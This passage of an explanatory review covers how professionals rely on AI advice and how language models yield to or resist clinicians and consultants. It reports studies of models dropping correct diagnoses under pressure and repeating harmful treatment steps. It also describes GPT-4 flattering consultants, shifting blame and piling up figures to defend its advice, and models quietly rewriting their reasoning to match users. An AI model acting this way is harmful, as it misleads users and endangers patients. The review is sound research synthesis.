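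By the same sum, participants in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment showed little discernment. The experiment asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, using reviews chosen so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Among participants who saw the advice without an explanation, RSR was 71.9% and RAIR 29.6%, a total of 101.5%. They kept their first answer in about 72% of the disagreements where the advice was wrong and about 70% of those where it was right. Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it mostly reflects reluctance to change answers. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised RAIR to 38.9% and left RSR at 69.5%, a total of about 108%. That suggests a little discernment, though the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant.

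Accuracy in that experiment also depended heavily on the choice of reviews. Without explanations, it fell from 55.5% to 53.9% after advice. The AI was right 86% of the time on reviews in general. If its advice had been right that often in the experiment, and participants had behaved the same way and made errors unrelated to the AI's, their accuracy would have risen by about nine points. An experimenter can make the same behaviour look harmful or helpful by choosing how often the advice is wrong.

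Other experiments suggest that explanations often affect how willing people are to follow advice more than how well they tell right advice from wrong. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that listed influential features, and a lower RSR than no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on how often people followed the advice was not measurably different when the advice was right than when it was wrong.

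RSR is often the less precise score, because when a competent professional works with a good model, there are few cases in which only the professional is right. With ten such cases, as in the invented example, each one moves RSR by ten percentage points. With open-ended questions, the professional and the model can also give different wrong answers. For example, the physician may say embolism and the model pneumonia when the patient has an inflamed heart lining. Neither score counts this case, even if the physician abandons her diagnosis for the model's.

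The scores also don't show why someone changed an answer. If pneumonia turns out to be right, RAIR rises whether a physician dropped embolism because the model's reply mentioned an old knee operation or because "the computer probably knows". Weight on advice doesn't capture the reason either.

### When there is no right answer

Many professional decisions have more than one defensible answer. For example, an analyst with incomplete survey data can drop the incomplete records (option A) or estimate the missing values (option B). If an AI agent recommends A and the analyst chooses A, the agent may have influenced the choice, or the same good reason may have led both to A. RAIR and RSR can't distinguish these explanations because neither option is wrong.

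Researchers can solve this by assigning the agent's lean, the option it is set to favour, with a coin flip. The flip has nothing to do with the merits of the options or the analysts' tastes, so any consistent difference between the two groups must come from the lean:

influence = share choosing A under lean A − share choosing A under lean B

In an invented trial, 50 analysts work with an agent that favours A, and 40 of them choose A. Another 50 work with an agent that favours B, and 20 of them choose A. The shares choosing A are 80% and 40%, so the agent's influence is 40 percentage points.

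The same result follows from p, the share of all analysts who chose whatever their agent favoured. Write a for the share choosing A under lean A, and b for the share choosing A under lean B. The analysts who followed a lean towards B are the ones who did not choose A, so their share is 1 − b. With groups of equal size, p is the average of the two:

p = (a + 1 − b) / 2, and therefore a − b = 2p − 1

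In the invented trial, 40 analysts followed a lean towards A and 30 followed a lean towards B, so p is 70%, and 2 × 0.7 − 1 is again 0.4.

A p of 50% therefore means no influence, because an analyst who ignores the agent will still match a coin flip half the time. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) used the same logic with AI agents as the subjects. The agents chose between products, and each product was the target in half of the trials. Without a nudge, they picked the target about 50% of the time. When the target was already selected on the screen, agents without a reasoning step picked it about 92% of the time, which is an influence of 84 points.

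The shortcut 2p − 1, where p is the share of analysts who match their agent's recommendation, works only when the two groups are the same size. Suppose 80 analysts get an agent that leans toward A and 20 get one that leans toward B, and 80% of analysts in each group choose A whatever the agent recommends. Then 64 of the first group and 4 of the second match their agent, so p is 68% and 2p − 1 gives an influence of 36 points. The true influence is zero, which is the result of subtracting the share of the second group that chose A from the share of the first.

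Writing down a first answer makes people more likely to keep it, as Deutsch and Gerard found with their line task. A random-lean trial avoids this effect because it needs no initial assessment. However, it measures influence on the group, not on any one analyst. The 40 points in the invented trial are the share of analysts who went along with the lean minus the share who reacted against it.

A large influence score can also reflect very little persuasion. An analyst with no preference between the two options may accept the agent's suggestion to save time, and this counts as much as an analyst being talked out of a firm preference. Asking people beforehand how strongly they prefer one option would help distinguish the two cases, but it would also commit them to a preference before they get the advice, which the method otherwise avoids.

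### Changes that would have happened anyway

People do not always give the same answer twice. A physician who rereads a borderline case after ten minutes may change her diagnosis without any advice. If she had seen a model's advice between the two readings, the judge-advisor design would count the same change as a response to the model. Some apparent harmful reversals and corrections are therefore probably changes that would have happened without the advice.

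A less obvious problem with weight on advice is that chance error in the first estimate can inflate it. If the physician's first estimate was unusually high by chance, her second will tend to be lower, and the model's estimate is also likely to be lower than her first. She then appears to move towards the advice even if she never read it.

These studies offer little direct evidence of how large the problem is. Before its main experiment, *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) tested ten students on decisions with two options and found that none changed an answer when the advice agreed with it. Ten people are too few to settle the matter, and agreement gives people a reason to keep their answer that they would lack if they were simply asked again. In the main experiment, participants received advice only when it contradicted them. They learned this, so they knew the AI disagreed as soon as advice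 appeared.

A comparison group that answers twice without advice is a better check. Conlon and Schwardmann asked people which way they leaned on a decision, then randomly assigned some of them to decide without an AI chat. They measured the chat's effect against how closely that group's final choices followed their first inclinations. The equivalent for RAIR and RSR would be to compare how often physicians with and without advice correct their own errors or abandon their own right answers.

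Inconsistent answers are less of a problem when the agent's lean is assigned at random. An analyst who picks an option at random will match the lean half the time, so random choices can create a difference between the groups only by luck. But they make the overall difference smaller than the one the lean produces among the other analysts, so a small trial with many undecided analysts could miss a real influence.

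## How models respond when a professional states a view or objects

Researchers can also reverse the roles and test how a language model's answer changes after a professional gives an opinion. In most of these experiments, the model's answer moves towards the professional's, sometimes even when the professional is wrong. But when management consultants questioned GPT-4's business advice, it argued for that advice more forcefully.

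### A clinician's lists in the prompt

Lopez and colleagues used 61 Case Records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, detailed accounts of real patients that end with a final diagnosis. They tested 21 variants of eight models, running several models at more than one reasoning setting, which controls how much working a model does before it answers. Each variant first read a case alone and listed possible diagnoses and next steps, such as tests to order. It then read the same case with a clinician's diagnoses and next steps attached and an instruction to do its own analysis. The researchers ran every case 20 times.

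A model and a clinician who read the same case will have some ideas in common anyway, so the researchers measured influence by how much the overlap changed. The share of runs in which the model listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and for next steps it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Models differed widely. The average share of the clinician's diagnoses that also appeared in the model's list rose by about 11 percentage points for one variant of Gemini 3 Pro and by 48.5 for one variant of Qwen3.

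Those lists came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis. After reading them, all 21 variants named the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 points. In another condition, the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, as an inexperienced colleague's might, and the models named it less often than they had alone, by an average of 5.4 points. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 variants.

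On average, models gained far more from good input than they lost from bad input, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The expert's list contained the answer, so a model could score by copying it, and Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning. The misleading list only omitted the answer, so to lose points, a model had to drop a diagnosis it would have reached on its own. GPT-4o did this often and lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting lost nothing.

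The misleading clinician also recommended next steps that could delay treatment or hurt the patient, and expert raters graded these by severity. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps in the most severe category, those that could lead to death, in at least one of 20 runs, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11.1%. A physician who holds a single conversation would see such advice less often than these figures suggest, because many of the steps appeared in only a few runs. On average, the variants repeated 32.1% of the most severe steps at least once, but only 5.3% in more than half of the runs.

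Models also responded to how sure the clinician sounded. GPT-5 without reasoning lost 10.4 points after misleading input. When the researchers added a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's text, the loss disappeared and the model still benefited from expert input.

### When the clinician argues back

In another experiment, each model chose one diagnosis from its list, and a clinician then challenged the choice. One challenge argued for the correct diagnosis and another for a plausible wrong one. Lopez and colleagues measured how often a model that had been wrong switched to the correct diagnosis, and how often a model that had been right kept its answer. These two rates are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance with the roles reversed, so a sum near 100% again means little discernment.

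| Model | Accepted a correction when wrong | Kept its diagnosis when right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 0.4% | 100.4% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 3.0% | 103.0% |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 93.5% | 25.4% | 118.9% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 11.9% | 93.4% | 105.3% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 54.3% | 140.7% |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning | 26.3% | 93.8% | 120.1% |

GPT-4o accepted almost every argument, while Qwen3 with reasoning accepted almost none. Neither was much better than chance at telling a good argument from a bad one. Most of the 21 model variants were less extreme, and were more likely to accept a correction than to abandon a correct diagnosis.

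More reasoning is often the first remedy people suggest for sycophancy. It made GPT-5 much better at keeping a correct diagnosis, but it also made the model reject most corrections, and the total fell by about 20 points. Part of that fall may come from the choice of cases, because a model that reasons more makes fewer errors to begin with, and the errors that remain may be harder to correct.

In 20 of the 21 variants, the model accepted a clinician's wrong diagnosis more often when it was plausible than when an expert would have ruled it out. GPT-4o still gave up a correct diagnosis 88.8% of the time for an alternative that the patient's data contradicted.

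The effect of giving reasons differed by model. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician supported the wrong one with findings from the case, and 16.5% of the time when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned the correct diagnosis less often when the clinician gave reasons (42.9%) than when the clinician gave none (73.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may evaluate an argument when it gets one but treat a bare assertion as the clinician's authoritative judgment, though they did not test this. If they are right, a physician who writes only "I think it's an embolism" could get more agreement from such a model than one who explains why.

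### The same argument inside and outside a conversation

A model that changes its answer when a clinician objects may be responding to the argument itself or to the fact that a user made it. To separate these explanations, Kim and Khashabi took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and challenged the first model with the second model's answer and reasoning. In one condition, the challenge came as a follow-up message from the user. In the other, the first model was given the question and both answers at once and had to choose the more accurate one. They tested eight models and chose the questions so that the first answer was right about half the time.

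The models chose the challenger's answer 56.1% of the time in conversation and 43.6% of the time when the two answers were presented side by side. Conversation made them more likely to replace both their wrong answers (66%, compared with 56% side by side) and their right ones (45%, compared with 31%). GPT-4o mini, however, switched to the challenger's answer less often in conversation.

Wording had a larger effect than the setting. A formal rebuttal that asked the model to assess a rival answer succeeded 24.1% of the time when it gave no reasons, 43.3% with half of the challenger's reasoning, and 56.1% with all of it. The casual sentence "The answer should be C", also without reasons, succeeded 84.5% of the time and made models abandon about three-quarters of their right answers. A model trained to follow instructions may have read that sentence as an instruction about what to write. If so,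 part of the measured sycophancy is closer to obedience, though a user who wanted a second opinion would be no better off.

Kim and Khashabi also read the conversations and found that the models seldom apologised when they changed their answers. More often, the models discarded or altered their earlier reasoning to fit the user's answer, which is as hard for a user to spot as content steering.

The experiment used templates instead of real users, and the questions had a fixed set of options. Switching an answer from B to C is simpler than rewriting an assessment, so the rates do not apply directly to a physician's open-ended question. The difference between conversation and side-by-side judging is more likely to apply there than the rates are, because the questions and arguments were the same in both.

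### What the word "expert" adds

A professional also gives the model a label for herself, such as "expert". Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested how much this kind of label matters when nothing else changes. They gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three data sets, which covered reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. Each prompt included a statement that one, three, five or nine experts, friends or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time, by chance, and came with no reasons.

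When nine experts all gave the same wrong answer to a reading question, the models repeated it 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% when the same answer came from nine language models. The models got between 10% and 12% of these questions wrong with no outside opinion, so 16.0% is a little above their ordinary error rate and 36.5% is about three times that rate. On the moral questions, the figures were 63.9% for experts and 38.7% for language models. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

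A second experiment set one language model against one person who gave the opposite answer. One expert's bare opinion rarely changed a model's answer. On reading questions, the models changed 7% of their answers when the person was an expert, and 91% of those changes were toward the expert's answer. When the person was a friend, they changed 4%, and only 40% of those changes were toward the friend's answer.

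Real experts are right more than half the time on questions in their field, but Bajaj and Tiganj made their experts right only half the time so that any extra weight a model gave them would be unearned. Their prompts only relayed the views of absent experts, but *Why LLMs Give In* also found higher odds of sycophancy towards people who described themselves as physicians.

### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

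The main evidence for the opposite response comes from a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues, describes what happened when consultants used GPT-4 on a business case and then tried to check its work. They had to recommend one of a fictitious company's clothing brands for investment. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the study included 244 consultants. The analysis of GPT-4's defences centres on the 72 who tried to validate its output.

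The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, Walsh reports, and sorted the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies into three classical categories:

- **Credibility:** GPT-4 apologised for an error but presented it as minor, displayed its calculations, or shifted the blame, for example by telling a consultant that they had not supplied any financial data.
- **Logic:** It added comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported its first conclusion.
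- **Emotion:** It echoed the consultant's wording, praised their input and wrote about the work as something "we" were doing together.

When a consultant questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, it apologized and flattered them but kept the recommendation. After further questions, it combined all three kinds of appeal. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

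The study supports a claim about how GPT-4 reacted to scrutiny but leaves open how often the consultants deferred to it. Walsh describes GPT-4's tactics in detail but doesn't say how many consultants changed their recommendation after encountering them. The summary of the researchers' own article, *Validating LLM Output?* in MIT Sloan Management Review, presents the effect on people as a possibility, saying the flood of data "could overwhelm them". Randazzo told Walsh that people end up persuaded or worn down. That may well be true, but confirming it would require comparing each consultant's judgment before and after the exchange.

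Another limit is that the coding records only the form of a reply, so it can't separate manipulation from explanation unless someone also checks whether the recommendation was worth defending. A table of figures counts as an appeal to logic whether the figures are sound or invented, and a good human analyst asked to defend a recommendation would also produce more figures.

Among other objections, Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning and technology, doubts that the business case has a correct answer and remarks that a business student might defend their approach against a professor too. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes an earlier randomised trial with 758 BCG consultants, in which several of the same researchers did mark one business case against a set answer. But a set answer doesn't rule out a reasonable argument for another choice. If there is one, some of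 what the later study calls persuasion bombing was ordinary disagreement.

Downes also considers the Greek categories dated, which seems a minor fault, since old categories can still describe new text. His complaint that the study used GPT-4, a model from 2023, is more serious. Developers have changed their training methods several times since then, so a current model may not defend a business recommendation in the same way. He adds that a language model told to "validate" its answer does roughly what people do when asked to do so, which may explain part of the finding.

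### Why a model might yield in one setting and defend in another

Kim and Khashabi varied the wording of a challenge while keeping the models and questions the same, but every version disputed the model's answer. None of these experiments also asked the same model to justify its answers to the same questions, so any explanation of why GPT-4 defended its advice is partly guesswork. The most obvious difference is that Kim and Khashabi's users nearly always named a rival answer, which the model could switch to, while many of the consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify what it had written. Asking for justification invites more arguments for the same answer, and GPT-4 supplied them. The physician might likewise get a longer case for pneumonia if she writes "Why do you think so?", whereas the model might quickly change its answer if she writes "It should be an embolism".

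The form of the answer probably matters too. In a multiple-choice test, the model must choose one letter, so it either changes its answer or keeps it. In a business recommendation, it can concede some points and keep its conclusion. GPT-4 could tell a consultant "You are correct in your assessment", amend a figure and still recommend the same brand. Researchers would call that reply sycophantic if they scored its tone and stubborn if they scored its recommendation.

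Models may also yield more when the question is harder for them, as people do. In Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment, models agreed with wrong experts most often on moral questions, where most of the models also did worst alone. Some of the difference arises by chance, because a model that makes more errors alone will also match a wrong expert's answer more often.

A model's response also depends on how much it can write before it commits to an answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a challenge contains no new information, such as a bare expression of doubt, reply length determines whether the model becomes sycophantic or corrects itself. With room to reason, the model can respond to the doubt by checking its work, but with little room it has to choose between its answer and the user's without checking either. This complicates the result for GPT-5, where more reasoning made corrections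 less likely to succeed. However, the two experiments tested different kinds of challenge, since in the GPT-5 experiment the clinician named a particular diagnosis and gave reasons for it.

A model can learn to yield to users even when every training example is correct. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic problems in which the user always gives the right answer and the model confirms it, a design that follows earlier work by Azarbal and colleagues. The model learned to confirm users' answers even when they were wrong. Agreeing with the user fits this training data as well as checking the arithmetic does, and is easier to learn.

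There is less evidence about why models defend their answers. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers in the consultant study, told Walsh that systems like GPT-4 are built for "adoption and stickiness". Researchers cannot test that explanation with conversation logs, because the logs do not show which part of a model's training led it to write as it did.

### Recent models and the cost of resistance

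Models still gave up correct answers in tests from late 2026. In a report that UNESCO and University College London launched in November, researchers challenged 15 models' correct answers about climate change. According to Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, all 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. The report doesn't break down these results by model, so readers can't tell whether the newest models did better. A University of Arizona study (2026) also found that seven models gave way to misinformed pressure in conversation.

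Illingworth tested the products most people use, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in 27 conversations. The conversations used three false statements about climate change and three kinds of pressure: plain disagreement, pretended expertise, and argument from made-up evidence. Only ChatGPT gave way, when it stopped correcting the false statement after Illingworth claimed to be a scientist. Nine conversations per product are too few to rank them, but the result fits the larger experiments on expert labels.

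Developers can try to reduce sycophancy through training or instructions, but a model that resists users may also resist correct information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a user's assertion with how often they adopt information from other sources. Half of the questions were ones the model had first got wrong, and for these the new information gave the correct answer. Models that adopted users' assertions less often were generally less likely to revise their answers at all. Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the correlation between the two rates was 0.90. Instructions against sycophancy did not remove this correlation, even though they mentioned only the user.

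*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tests remedies for sycophancy by having the user send a second message that either applies pressure without support or provides real evidence. A good remedy should make the model resist the pressure and respond to the evidence. Several methods, applied either during training or while the model was running, often improved one behaviour but worsened the other. The two behaviours relied on overlapping parts of the network, which may explain why they are hard to separate. An attempt to suppress only the tendency to give in to pressure brought modest gains that varied by model.

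A remedy for sycophancy can also make a model dispute things that are true. *Room to Reconsider* cites an analysis in which steering a model along an internal direction associated with sycophancy also suppressed agreement with users who were right. Researchers who train models against sycophancy already guard against this. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes training data that pair each trivia question with two users, one who believes a wrong answer and one who believes the right one. The training rewards the model for correcting the first and agreeing with the second, so the model can't earn the full reward by disagreeing with everyone.

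The experiments give good reason to expect that models will resist needlessly when developers suppress sycophancy crudely, but they don't establish that this has happened in a product that professionals use. GPT-5 rejected most correct arguments at its higher reasoning settings, which looks like an example. However, Lopez and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning, not the training, so training against sycophancy may not have contributed.

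## Physicians who see a model's diagnosis

Physicians who answer a question alone and then see a language model's answer usually end up more accurate, but they also give up some right answers and reject much correct advice. In most of the experiments, they see the model's answer only once, so the results describe their first reaction, before any back-and-forth with the model.

### Forty-six physicians, asked twice

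Chanda and colleagues provide the most complete count. In their study, 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook and has a language model answer from the passages it finds. The screen also showed the passages the model had cited. The physician rated whether each passage supported the model's answer, then kept or changed their own answer. The language model was Llama-4 Scout, which Meta released in April 2025 and which a hospital can run on its own computers.

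Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 errors and gave up 23 right answers. Thirty-seven of them did better after seeing CORA's answers, eight did equally well and one did worse. Combining these totals with the paper's counts of disagreements shows where the changes came from:

| First answer | Model's answer | Decisions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
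| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Physicians adopted correct advice in 110 of 171 cases, a RAIR of 64.3%, and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48, an RSR of 64.6%. The two rates add up to about 129%, well above the 100% expected if physicians could not tell correct advice from wrong. This makes sense, because they knew the subject and could read the model's sources.

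Physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one 23 times, and the model was wrong in only 17 of those cases. In the other six, the model had agreed with the physician's right answer, so the change cannot have been deference to the model's answer. Those six changes were probably slips or second thoughts.

Some physicians may also have corrected themselves simply because they answered a second time. Chanda and colleagues had no group that answered twice without AI, so they couldn't measure this directly. If it happened often, some physicians should have corrected their answers in the 44 decisions where both they and the model were wrong, but none did. This is only partial evidence, because those questions were probably harder than average and a model that repeats an error may discourage further thought. Still, the model's answer or its sources probably produced most of the 110 corrections.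 The experiment can't separate the effects of the two, because no group saw the answer without the citations or the passages without the answer.

Physicians were just as willing to revise with an older model. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor describing chest pain and asked four multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, the physicians consulted the 2023 version of GPT-4 and could then change their answer. The actor was a white man for half of the physicians and a Black woman for the other half, because the study also tested for bias. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% in the first group and from 63% to 80% in the second.

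Much of that gain came from one question, which only 12% of the physicians got right at first. The correct choice was to give full-dose aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, as GPT-4 advised, but 62% preferred a stress test within two or three days. When the researchers repeated the prompt in May 2024, the version then available sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have confirmed the error most of the physicians made. The study therefore shows that physicians will accept good advice, but gives little evidence of how they would handle bad advice. A researcher also watched each session by video, so some participants may have revised their answers partly to appear open-minded.

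Physicians gave up more correct diagnoses in some experiments than in others. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, physicians made 1,680 diagnoses before and after seeing a model's output. They corrected 435 errors and kept all 808 of their correct diagnoses. That is surprising, because Chanda and colleagues' participants dropped a few right answers even when the model agreed with them. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians corrected 35.4% to 47.2% of their errors but sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's incorrect one.

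### When a citation seems to support the answer

Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment were much more likely to adopt the model's answer if they judged that at least one citation supported it. This helped them when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
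| Resisted wrong advice (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

It was reasonable for physicians to pay attention to the citations, which carried some information. In the disagreements in the table, physicians judged a citation supportive in 71% of the cases where the model was right and 48% of those where it was wrong. But that is a weak signal, and physicians changed their behaviour a great deal in response to it. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can concern the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question. Citing such a passage may do more harm than citing nothing, because it makes a wrong answer look checked.

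The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval is 17.2% to 52.6% for the 34.8% figure and 79.2% to 100% for the 92.0% figure. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The cause is also uncertain, because the researchers did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, and those already leaning towards the answer may have read its sources generously. The instructions told them to judge support separately from their belief in the answer, but people can't always do that. A randomised version of the study could pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match the topic, or with no passages at all.

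Physicians might also treat citations differently at work than in the experiment, which highlighted the relevant sentences and required physicians to rate every cited passage before deciding. A busy physician might see that a reply has three references and never open them.

### Wrong advice planted on purpose

CORA's answer was wrong in only 92 of the 736 decisions, which leaves few cases for studying deference. Researchers can get more by planting errors, as Qazi and colleagues (2025) did in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024, alongside their usual resources.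 Half were offered the recommendations as GPT-4o had written them, and the rest were offered versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. Scores for the final diagnosis alone were 90.5% and 76.1%. The scale for final diagnoses in MedPath's copy of the trial's registration gives half marks for a reasonable alternative, so these last two scores are not simply percentages of correct diagnoses.

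The average probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because only three of the six cases contained a planted error. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, they differed by about 28 points on the flawed cases. Some physicians also never consulted the recommendations, so the difference may have been even larger among those who did.

Part of the 14-point difference may reflect missing help rather than deference, because the comparison group received correct advice and no group worked without AI. A physician who recognised and ignored a flawed recommendation still had to find the diagnosis herself, so she could score lower than a colleague who was given the right one. The trial also recorded no initial assessments, so it can't show how many physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis. And because every participant had taken the AI course, the trial shows that the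 course didn't eliminate the damage, but not whether it reduced it.

One experiment shows how much it can matter to compare consultations where physicians see an AI's suggestions with ones where they don't. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family physicians conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built mainly on GPT-4o listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the physicians saw its suggestions only in randomly chosen consultations.

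When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave it as their first diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. Most of the matches would therefore probably have happened anyway, because physicians and models make some of the same wrong diagnoses. The 17-point difference is consistent with physicians deferring to the assistant, but it was not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen difficult cases, and easier ones might produce fewer shared errors.

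### What the explanation looks like

How a model presents a diagnosis may affect how critically a physician reads it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. All diagnosed the same 20 cases, each from a short description and one or two scans. The first group had no help from a model. The second saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, and the fourth a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The experiment took place in late 2025 but used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024.

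Radiologists who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without a model. The gains from the diagnosis alone (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were too small to distinguish from chance.

Spitzer and colleagues also measured how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. The ranges below cover both correct and incorrect explanations.

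| What the radiologist saw | Matched GPT-4 when it was right | Matched GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five, first diagnosis | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians check the model's work. A radiologist can compare each step with the scan and notice any that don't match it. They suggest that a list of five diagnoses makes physicians feel that the right one must be on it, so they stop looking for others.

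The results support the warning about lists better than the praise for reasoning. Radiologists who saw only a diagnosis resisted wrong answers about as well as those who read the reasoning. GPT-4 was also right in 16 of the 20 cases when the prompt asked for reasoning, and in 15 when it asked only for a diagnosis. The advantage of reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for the model's accuracy, but it was no longer significant when they looked only at cases in which all three versions were equally right or wrong.

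Even the result for lists is tentative. GPT-4's first-ranked diagnosis was wrong in seven cases and its step-by-step diagnosis in four, so a few tempting errors could account for much of the difference. The radiologists also recorded no answer before seeing the advice, and, as with the hidden assistant, some of them would have made the same mistake without it.

### When physicians rely on the model too little

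In Chanda and colleagues' data, physicians erred more often by rejecting CORA's correct advice than by following its wrong advice, which is the mistake that much of the concern about AI in medicine focuses on. They rejected correct advice 61 times when their own answer was wrong, and gave up 17 right answers for wrong advice. If they had copied CORA every time, they would have been right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, compared with the 82.6% they achieved.

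Newer models have not removed the problem. The 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM*, by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), includes a randomised experiment with 101 US physicians in general fields such as family medicine. Each wrote management plans for six cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The cases were based on questions that physicians had sent to specialists. An automated grader compared the plans with specialists' ratings of which actions were appropriate for each case.

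Physicians scored higher with access to AI, but still lower than leading models alone. One reason, according to the chat records, is that GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that physicians left out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculate that if physicians had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's responses in those chats.

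A physician may leave out a suggestion without rejecting it, for example because follow-up advice seems too obvious to write down. The grader counted an action as omitted if the plan implied it but did not state it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The physicians also gave no initial assessment, so the experiment can't show whether they disagreed with GPT-5.4 or just didn't use all of its reply.

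Other trials show the same pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that, among 50 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored about the same on diagnostic reasoning as those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone did better than either group. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews two later trials in which AI improved physicians' performance, but physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. One of these trials, by Everett and colleagues, tested the AI as both a first and a second opinion.

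According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having a physician correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. They cite an analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, in which adding a human lowered performance where the AI had been better alone, though adding AI helped where the human had been better. They also say that highly trained experts are the most prone to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a system's advice even after learning that it is more accurate.

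Two of the essay's authors have financial interests in medical AI, but the evidence they cite comes from other researchers and deserves an answer on its merits. Most of it comes from simulations, as the authors acknowledge. A physician at a bedside can notice things that nobody typed into the model, such as a swollen calf, whereas in a written case both receive much the same facts. Experiments with written cases therefore leave out some of the best reasons to disagree with a model.

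A physician also can't tell from an average what to do in a particular case. Copying CORA would have corrected the 61 errors that physicians kept, but they would also have lost the 31 right answers they kept despite wrong advice. If they had adopted CORA's answer only when it was right, they would have reached 94%. Nobody can do that perfectly, but the gap between 87.5% and 94% shows how much good judgment could add, even when the model is more accurate than the physicians.

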